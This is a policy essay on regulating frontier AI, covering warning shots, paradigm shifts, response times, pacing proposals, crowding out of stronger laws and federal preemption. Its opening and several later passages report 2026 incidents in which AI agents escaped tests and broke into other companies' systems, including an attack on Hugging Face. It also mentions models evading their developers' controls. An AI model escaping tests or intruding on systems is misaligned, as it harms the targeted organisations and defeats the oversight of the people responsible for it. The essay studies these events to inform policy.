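A warning shot is a limited AI accident or attack that alerts people to a larger danger in time to act. The incidents of 2026 fit this description well. Agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems. As far as anyone knows, nobody was injured, and governments responded. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, directly links California's executive order on AI to alarm about these events. So the third premise is wrong about today's agents, which have produced many small failures.

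It may still be right about their successors. Some of what people learned in 2026 was about organisations, for example that a company can notice an early sign of trouble without recognising its importance. That lesson should still apply after a paradigm shift. Other lessons were technical. For example, investigators learned a lot about the agents' motives from chains of thought, but that method would not help with a system that had none. A government might also become very good at preventing break-ins by language-model agents and see no reason to worry about a new design that had never broken into anything.

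Small failures can even be misleading evidence about the risk of large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them did little to prevent an explosion. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they reduced minor incidents and assumed that the risk of a catastrophe had fallen too.

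### Byrnes's argument for a sudden paradigm shift

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the next paradigm might give almost no warning:

1. The human brain shows that a much more powerful learning method is possible. Its design fits in a fairly small genome, yet the same design learned to farm, do science and build rockets.
2. Large language models lack this method and will never reach superhuman general intelligence, however much developers enlarge or refine them.
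3. Researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results openly will probably find it sooner or later.
4. It will need very little computation. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train and run an AI as capable and as fast as a human.
5. Such a system could therefore go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability before the world had prepared for it.

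If this is right, most of the six tools would have little to apply to. An unimpressive research program causes no incidents and has no customers. Its developer might have no revenue, and the few people who understood it might not think it dangerous.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier, but offers counterexamples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, have roughly matched it without clearly beating it, which may mean that further gains depend mostly on scale. The estimate of one graphics card is also doubtful. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If an equivalent model needed one byte for each, it would need 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. Byrnes could reply that a connection in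 the brain contributes less than a number in a model, and nobody knows the right comparison.

Who finds the new method also matters. Byrnes expected language models to be at most useful research tools in the search, and compared the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for over 160 years. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, which makes it more plausible that a leading company's own models will find the next paradigm. Regulators would then at least know which companies to watch.

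Narayanan and Kapoor argue the opposite. They say that spreading a technology through the economy takes much longer than inventing it, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took around 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity. On this view, a new kind of AI would have only limited uses for years, and its first failures would be small.

This is a good argument about accidents in hospitals or factories, where somebody has to install the AI before it can do harm. It is weaker for agents that act over the internet. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face without Hugging Face adopting anything.

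### How long a response takes

Even a clear warning is useless if the response comes too late. The period after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach shows how quickly one fairly motivated government responded.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents carried out the attack | 0 |
| 10 August | A California official says SB 53 required no report | 20 |
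| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their investigation | 36 |
| 18 September | Governor Newsom issues an executive order on AI safety | 59 |
| 23 September | Newsom names experts to advise on it | 64 |
| 18 November | The state publishes recommendations | 120 |

The recommendations, which include a power to order an emergency shutdown, are not binding. The legislature would have to turn them into law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, 529 days after the disclosure. An urgent bill could take effect immediately, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

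California could have acted earlier. According to Kuang, the order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and the narrower SB 53, thinks choosing SB 53 was a mistake.

AI developers move faster than this. In 2025, OpenAI released o3 on 16 April and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 186 days apart. At that pace, California took up to one model generation to produce recommendations, and a law that took effect in January 2028 would arrive roughly three to five generations after the warning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord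 of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

California has not been slow by historical standards, though:

| Disaster | New American law | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| A medicine containing a poisonous solvent kills more than 100 people, 1937 | Companies must submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, 1938 | About 8 months |
| Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon and 128 people die, 1956 | Congress creates a single federal aviation agency, 1958 | About 26 months |
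| A German company withdraws thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects, 1961 | Companies must also prove that new drugs work, 1962 | About 10 months |
| A second Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2019 | Congress reforms how regulators certify aircraft, 2020 | About 21 months |

In the last case, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also took much faster action, grounding the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, because it already had the power to do so. This suggests that a government's speed in an emergency depends less on how fast it can legislate than on which powers it already has. Officials also have to be willing to use those powers, since the FAA could have grounded the planes after the first crash but let them keep flying.

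Response time can be added to the earlier formula for early warning. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of *c* a year and a government needs *L* years to act, the chance that none happens in the meantime is e^(−*cL*). Multiplying this by the 86% chance of a warning in the earlier reporting example gives the chance of a warning with enough time to act. Suppose the response takes 17 months, about as long as an ordinary California law. The chance falls to 74% if a catastrophe would otherwise happen about once every ten years, and to 42% if one would happen about once every two years. An agency that could act within 60 days would raise the 42% to 79%. These rates are invented, but they show that slow institutions matter more when the technology is more dangerous. If the danger were also growing, delay would reduce the chance by more than the formula implies.

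### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting earlier is also difficult. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and health experts were objecting by 1925. But carmakers and refineries built their products around it, and the United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996.

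In the evidence dilemma, which Singer and colleagues also describe, the danger is an entrenched bad rule. Collingridge worried about an entrenched technology.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could correct easily, and looking hard for mistakes, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. The six tools suit this approach, because monitoring and reporting reveal mistakes, and companies can revise safety frameworks quickly. But the approach assumes that society survives its mistakes, so it helps little if the first serious one is irreversible.

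A paradigm shift in AI could make the dilemma worse. Officials would again know little about the technology, but people would already depend on AI. Companies with data centres, software and a billion users could move those users to a new design in weeks, whereas leaded petrol gained customers gradually. The new system might exist for only a short period before many people relied on it, and any rule requiring a check before release would apply during that period.

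### Harm without an incident

Some irreversible harm might never produce an event that anyone could report. One of Bostrom's categories, "whimpers", covers a civilisation that gradually but irrevocably loses the things people value. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how something like this could happen even if AI never rebels. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. People might also find it harder to object, since they would have less money and influence.

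Taxes show how this could work. In 2024 about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead might care more about those companies and less about voters.

Every step could be legal and popular. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would have no incident to report. The accountants could not sue the AI's developer for making a good product, and the developer's employees would see no misconduct to expose. Approval before release would not help much either, since each model could pass every test and the harm would come from millions of separate decisions to use the models.

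Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence across society. A government could track, for instance, the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on wages, or how many of its decisions are made by AI without human review, and agree in advance to reconsider its policies if a figure passed a set level. These measures would not depend on AI architecture. Voters could reverse gradual changes while they still had the power to, which makes this kind of harm less urgent than a sudden catastrophe. But Collingridge's point about dependence applies here too, because each year of reliance on AI would make reversal harder.

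### Powers to stop or slow development

Critics of the six tools usually want governments to have preventive powers. Governments could require approval before a company trains or releases a powerful model, order a company to shut down a dangerous model, or limit how fast companies improve their models.

Thalidomide is good evidence for requiring approval before sale. Under the 1938 law, the company that wanted to sell it in the United States had to submit evidence of safety. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence inadequate in 1960 and kept asking for more. While the agency waited, doctors elsewhere discovered what the drug did to unborn children. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out samples for trials. The law worked even though the people who wrote it had never heard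 of thalidomide, because it put the burden of proof on the seller. But Congress passed it only after an earlier medicine had killed more than 100 people, so even this success depended on learning from a disaster that the country could survive.

Amodei has proposed a combination of such powers for AI. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail:

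- Companies would assess risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the public risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
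- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it used a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government would block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei wants these powers to supplement liability. He argues that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone, and that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

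Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the pretraining delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

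Several critics calculate that these steps would gain little time, though Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that humans would lose control after six more generations of models. If progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 60 days would add almost a year. But progress would continue, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for this and estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by 126 days and 14-day waits by 37. Lifland's estimates are similar, and put the effect of the pretraining delay at two to three days.

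These figures come from closely related models of how fast AI can improve itself, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The figures also measure only delay. A 60-day wait might be valuable if an agency used it to test the model and had the power to extend it, much as Kelsey used the review period for thalidomide. Without that power, 60 days would be too short for almost any political response, given that California needed 59 days just to issue an executive order.

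### What these powers would cost

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One drawback is that it would delay useful products. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases within ten years, would accept some delay but rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

Drug regulation gives some idea of how large this loss could be. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs in the United States fell from an average of about 41 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year afterwards, with little benefit to patients. The amendments probably did not cause all of the fall, because the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, which had not adopted the same rules.

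A second drawback is strategic. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Lifland argues that if making superintelligent AI safe takes many years, this lead is too short for the United States to gain enough time by slowing down alone, so it should pause research and try to negotiate an international agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 staff of AI companies, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to pace development across the whole frontier did not yet exist. In September, the White House made a modest start by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

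Officials would also make mistakes. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because the science of assessing AI risk is too weak to settle them. An emergency shutdown would be especially hard to order, because hospitals and businesses might depend on the model. Officials would have to weigh the immediate, visible harm of turning it off against a danger that might be delayed and hard to see.

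### Whether the stronger powers depend on architecture

These powers would act earlier than the six tools, but a change in AI design could defeat many of them too.

| Power | What officials need | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Advance knowledge of who will train a powerful system | A small team trains one cheaply |
| Approval before release | A release, and tests that suit the system | The developer uses the system only internally, or old tests miss new dangers |
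| Emergency shutdown | Control of every computer that runs the system | Users have downloaded copies |
| Waiting period | Separate models whose abilities officials can compare | One system learns continually |
| Embedded evaluators | A known company, and evaluators who understand its work | The developer is unknown, or its system is unreadable |

Embedded evaluators probably depend least on architecture, since someone with an employee's access can ask new questions when the technology changes. Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, so an unknown team could still escape it.

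The measures used for pacing may depend much more on architecture. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new way to measure capability using perplexity. In its usual sense, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it would not measure the capability of a system that learned by controlling robots. Lifland prefers limiting the computation that companies use for AI research, which avoids disputes over capability tests but assumes that progress needs a lot of computation.

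Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and put every collection of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 under international monitoring. They recognise that more efficient methods would weaken this limit, so they would also ban the publication of research into them. The ban would make the limit last longer, but it would greatly restrict scientific freedom, and a government would have to decide which research the ban covered.

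If one person could train a dangerous system on a gaming computer, as in Byrnes's scenario, the six tools would act too late, but officials would also have no training run to approve and no data centre to shut down. Byrnes doubts that current efforts to delay such a system are helping, and wants researchers to work out how to make it safe long before anyone builds it. The case for approval and pacing is stronger if the next paradigm comes from a large company, because officials could then find the system in time to stop it.

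## Whether a minimal core crowds out stronger rules

A government could adopt the six tools now and add powers to approve, slow or shut down AI systems later. Critics worry about crowding out, in which passing a weak measure delays a stronger one or makes it less likely. This could happen in four ways:

- People hear that the government has acted and stop worrying about the problem.
- Lawmakers spend their limited time on the weak law and then move on to other subjects.
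- Companies use the weak law, or their own voluntary measures, as an argument against a strong law.
- Congress passes a weak national law that forbids states to go further.

A federal ban on stricter state rules is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules.

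A modest law could instead make the next one easier to pass, because it may create an office, train officials and produce evidence.

Some crowding out may be a price worth paying. Suppose a strong law has a chance *q*₁ of passing each year, so that society waits an average of 1/*q*₁ years for it. A modest law would provide a share *b* of the strong law's benefit in the meantime, but would lower the yearly chance of the strong law to *q*₂. The modest law is worth passing if

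(1 − *b*)/*q*₂ < 1/*q*₁

A modest law is worth passing if it reduces the yearly chance of a strong law by a smaller share than *b*, the fraction of the strong law's benefit that the modest law provides. If the modest law provides 30% of the benefit and the strong law would otherwise have a 20% chance of passing each year, the modest law is worth passing as long as that chance stays above 14%. For an irreversible catastrophe that only the strong law could prevent, *b* is close to zero, so even a small delay to the strong law could outweigh the modest law's benefit.

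### Experiments on public support

In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether offering a weaker policy reduces public support for a stronger one. They compared a carbon tax with a "nudge" that put households on a green electricity plan by default. The tax would cut emissions much more, but it would cost people money. In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70% chose to introduce the tax when it was the only option. When participants could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, only 55% chose the tax.

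Participants might have disliked introducing two policies at once, so the researchers ran another experiment with 802 people. The green nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but a nudge about retirement saving left it at 44%. People seem to have treated the green nudge as a substitute for the tax.

People with policy experience also showed the effect. The researchers surveyed 641 alumni of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. The tax had 76% support when they considered it first and 59% when they considered the nudge first.

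The last experiment is the most useful for anyone designing a modest law. Support for the tax was 60% when participants considered the nudge first, but 72% if the researchers also told them how little the nudge would achieve. This information did not noticeably reduce support for the nudge. Supporters of a modest AI law might therefore limit crowding out by admitting that the law is modest. Governor Newsom has done this to some extent, since the advocacy group ARI quotes him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

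The choices were hypothetical, and in an experiment with 800 people the effect was about eight percentage points and not statistically significant. A carbon tax also takes money from the people answering the survey, whereas strict AI rules would mostly cost a few companies, so the public has less reason to want an easy alternative.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Most leading AI developers had published safety frameworks before any law required it, which is fairly close to full participation.

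Companies may do this deliberately. In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays public rules. That could still benefit society overall. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that the benefits depend on companies making a genuine effort, which outsiders have often been unable to check in AI.

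None of these experiments tested a mandatory law like SB 53. Mandatory disclosure might reassure people more than a voluntary promise, but it also gives critics information they can use to argue for stronger rules.

### The ozone treaty and the spam law

The Montreal Protocol shows how a weak agreement can become a strong one. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts in the chemicals destroying it. The protocol, added in 1987, required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998. That cut was too small to restore the ozone layer. But the protocol also required expert reviews at least every four years, and a large majority of members could tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without waiting for every country to ratify the change. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs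 by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries.

The protocol had advantages that an AI law may lack. Scientists had agreed on the cause of the damage by 1988, and chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell. Even so, the protocol's rules for updating itself made it much easier for governments to act on the new evidence.

In American law on junk email, however, a weaker federal rule displaced a stronger state one. In September 2003 California passed a law banning most unsolicited commercial email, which would have let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Before it took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which allows companies to email people until they opt out and gives ordinary recipients no right to sue. The federal act overrode most of California's law, leaving states only rules against falsehood and deception. More than 20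 years later, companies can still send the first message without permission.

### From SB 1047 to the November 2026 recommendations

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was much stronger than SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training began, make sure they could shut models down, assess risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

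According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered all large models regardless of risk instead of high-risk models of every size. He also made a crowding-out argument in his veto message, warning that this approach could give the public "a false sense of security".

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposed lighter duties. The objection to regulating by size therefore can't fully explain why the earlier bill failed. The lighter duties probably mattered more. CSIS finds that in other states, too, the most ambitious bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

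New York's RAISE Act looks like a case of crowding out. The final version dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and copied much of California's weaker law, SB 53. That law gave New York's governor and the industry an obvious compromise. But without that compromise, Governor Hochul might have vetoed a stronger bill, as Governor Newsom did with SB 1047 in California.

Illinois, by contrast, added annual audits to the Californian template. Its legislators had been considering audits since 2025, so the idea did not come from the Hugging Face breach. It may not have come from SB 53 either, but SB 53 gave Illinois auditors something to check, since a company must have a published framework before anyone can audit its compliance.

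California then moved back towards SB 1047 and in some respects beyond it. In September 2026, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told state agencies to study four changes:

- placing independent verifiers inside the largest developers' offices;
- having outsiders verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- broadening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases of lost control.

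The order also moved up the deadline for SB 813's criteria for independent verifiers from January 2028 to May 2027. This is a small example of a modest law preparing the way for a stronger one, because the voluntary verification system SB 813 set up could later be used for mandatory checks.

The agencies reported in November. According to the Governor of California, they recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

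*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers rather than wait.

### What the Californian sequence shows

SB 53 did not stop California from considering stronger rules. The recommendations for them came 415 days after Newsom signed it. But they are not yet law, and the Hugging Face breach happened between the signing and the recommendations. The executive order cites agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Nobody can know whether California would have gone this far without those events, or whether it would have acted sooner if SB 53 had never passed.

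SB 53 probably helped in some ways by giving officials a text to amend and, when the state announced that the breach did not require a report, exposing a specific gap. It may also have helped the state attract expertise. Singer and colleagues note that Michael Chen, who worked on their study of how to implement the law, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. However, two other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

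Choosing the weaker law also had a drawback. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included some incidents in which a model acted without a user's request. The Hugging Face breach would have been more likely to qualify under that definition, although lawyers could still have argued about how much the risk had increased.

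Congress offers a rough comparison with California's legislature. It had no frontier AI law to make it complacent, and it learned of the same incidents, but by late November 2026 it had still not passed one. This is only weak evidence that leaving a gap does not quickly lead to a strong law, because the two legislatures differ in many other ways.

### The federal dispute

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on most state AI rules, which was part of President Trump's spending package, according to GovTech. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself displace state laws, so the main dispute is about what Congress should pass.

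Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, a month before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters reporting on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes that draft in some detail.

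| Draft | What it would require or allow | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| House, June 2026 | Large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks | No state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years |
| Senate, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models design them to prevent catastrophe, and the government can block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
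| Anthropic, October 2026 | Registered outside evaluators test models, and the government can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

The June draft shows how a ceiling could cause problems after a paradigm shift. It would have imposed duties only on large developers while barring state laws about the development of any AI model. If a small team found a cheap way to build a dangerous system, the federal duties would not apply to it, and no state could pass a law covering that development until the three-year preemption ended. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

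The Senate talks also show how scarce lawmakers' time is. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. If Congress passes a frontier AI law, it may not return to the subject for years. It passed its main law on toxic chemicals in 1976 and did not substantially revise it until 2016.

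Anthropic's draft caused the sharpest argument about crowding out stronger rules. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

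In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation when Congress seems unusually willing to act. Hashim adds that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop legally than it is now. This is plausible because the federal government has already intervened without a specific law. ARI says that in June the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. A law with a demanding test for blocking models could make such interventions harder to defend in court, though it would also make them less arbitrary.

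Anthropic replied that the draft reflected policies it had openly advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". By late November, its chief executive was proposing much stronger powers, including mandatory waits between models.

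The draft is stronger than SB 53 in some respects, because SB 53 requires no outside evaluation and gives nobody the power to block a model. It could have been a useful addition to state law as a minimum standard. The main danger is that it might replace stronger state powers, such as those California is now considering, with a power that officials could use only when a catastrophe was already close.

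### Why a state law may not work nationally

ARI opposes proposals to make SB 53 a national law as it stands in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, which identifies four gaps: SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, no minimum standard for their safety practices, no easy way to update it at the national level and no emergency powers. A company that discovered a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would not have to reduce that risk unless its own framework required it.

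The most important argument about crowding out concerns how easily a legislature can update a law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can fairly easily fix a weak law. Congress can take years to change a law even when most members support the change. The same minimal law could therefore be a reasonable first step in California but delay stronger rules for years if Congress passed it.

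There is still a good case for one national rule. AI companies sell the same models everywhere, and a federal agency could draw on classified intelligence and the expertise of the nuclear weapons laboratories. A national rule would also protect people in the 47 states without a frontier AI law. Aviation shows that a national regulator with strong powers can work well, and few people would want each state to certify aircraft separately.

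The three existing state laws are very similar and apply mainly to very large companies, so the common complaint that a patchwork of laws is costly is weak in their case. It would become stronger if states adopted conflicting technical standards or gave themselves emergency powers. If California ordered a company to shut down a model, hospitals in Ohio might lose a system they depended on, although nobody in Ohio had voted for the officials who ordered it. Shutdown orders are therefore a better candidate for national control than disclosure or whistleblower protection.

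### Floors, review dates and the power to update

Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America. ARI would accept some preemption, but only after Congress passed a strong law, and only for the specific functions the law covered, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. States could regulate everything else. This would largely prevent the gap in the June draft, unless courts decided that Congress had chosen to exempt a class of developers it had left out.

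ARI also wants Congress not to block lawsuits, and cigarette regulation shows why Congress should write that into the law explicitly. A 1969 federal law barred states from imposing their own health requirements on cigarette advertising, without mentioning claims for damages. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the law blocked some lawsuits accusing manufacturers of failing to warn smokers. Similar wording in an AI law could weaken liability for harm caused by AI.

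Congress has used a compromise between a floor and a ceiling for car emissions since 1967. States generally can't set their own standards for new cars, but California can seek permission for stricter ones, and other states may copy them. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. But the arrangement depends on continued federal support. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's permissions.

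A ceiling that expires is less dangerous than a permanent one, because Congress has to reconsider it. But at the pace OpenAI and Anthropic released major models in 2025, the three years in the June draft would have covered roughly six to ten model generations. If only the ceiling expires, companies that want a single national rule have a reason to accept stronger duties in exchange for renewing it. But if the federal duties expire too, companies could do better by blocking any renewal.

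A scheduled review achieves little unless somebody can act on its findings. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's yearly review leads only to advice for the legislature. Officials could not lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. ARI wants an agency to be able to change which models and developers are covered, what safety frameworks must contain and which incidents companies must report.

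After a paradigm shift, the agency might also need to replace a compute threshold with another trigger. Even the Montreal Protocol did not allow that kind of change to be made quickly, since adding new chemicals required an amendment that countries had to ratify. Congress would have to explicitly give the agency this wider power to replace the threshold, because in 2024 American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.
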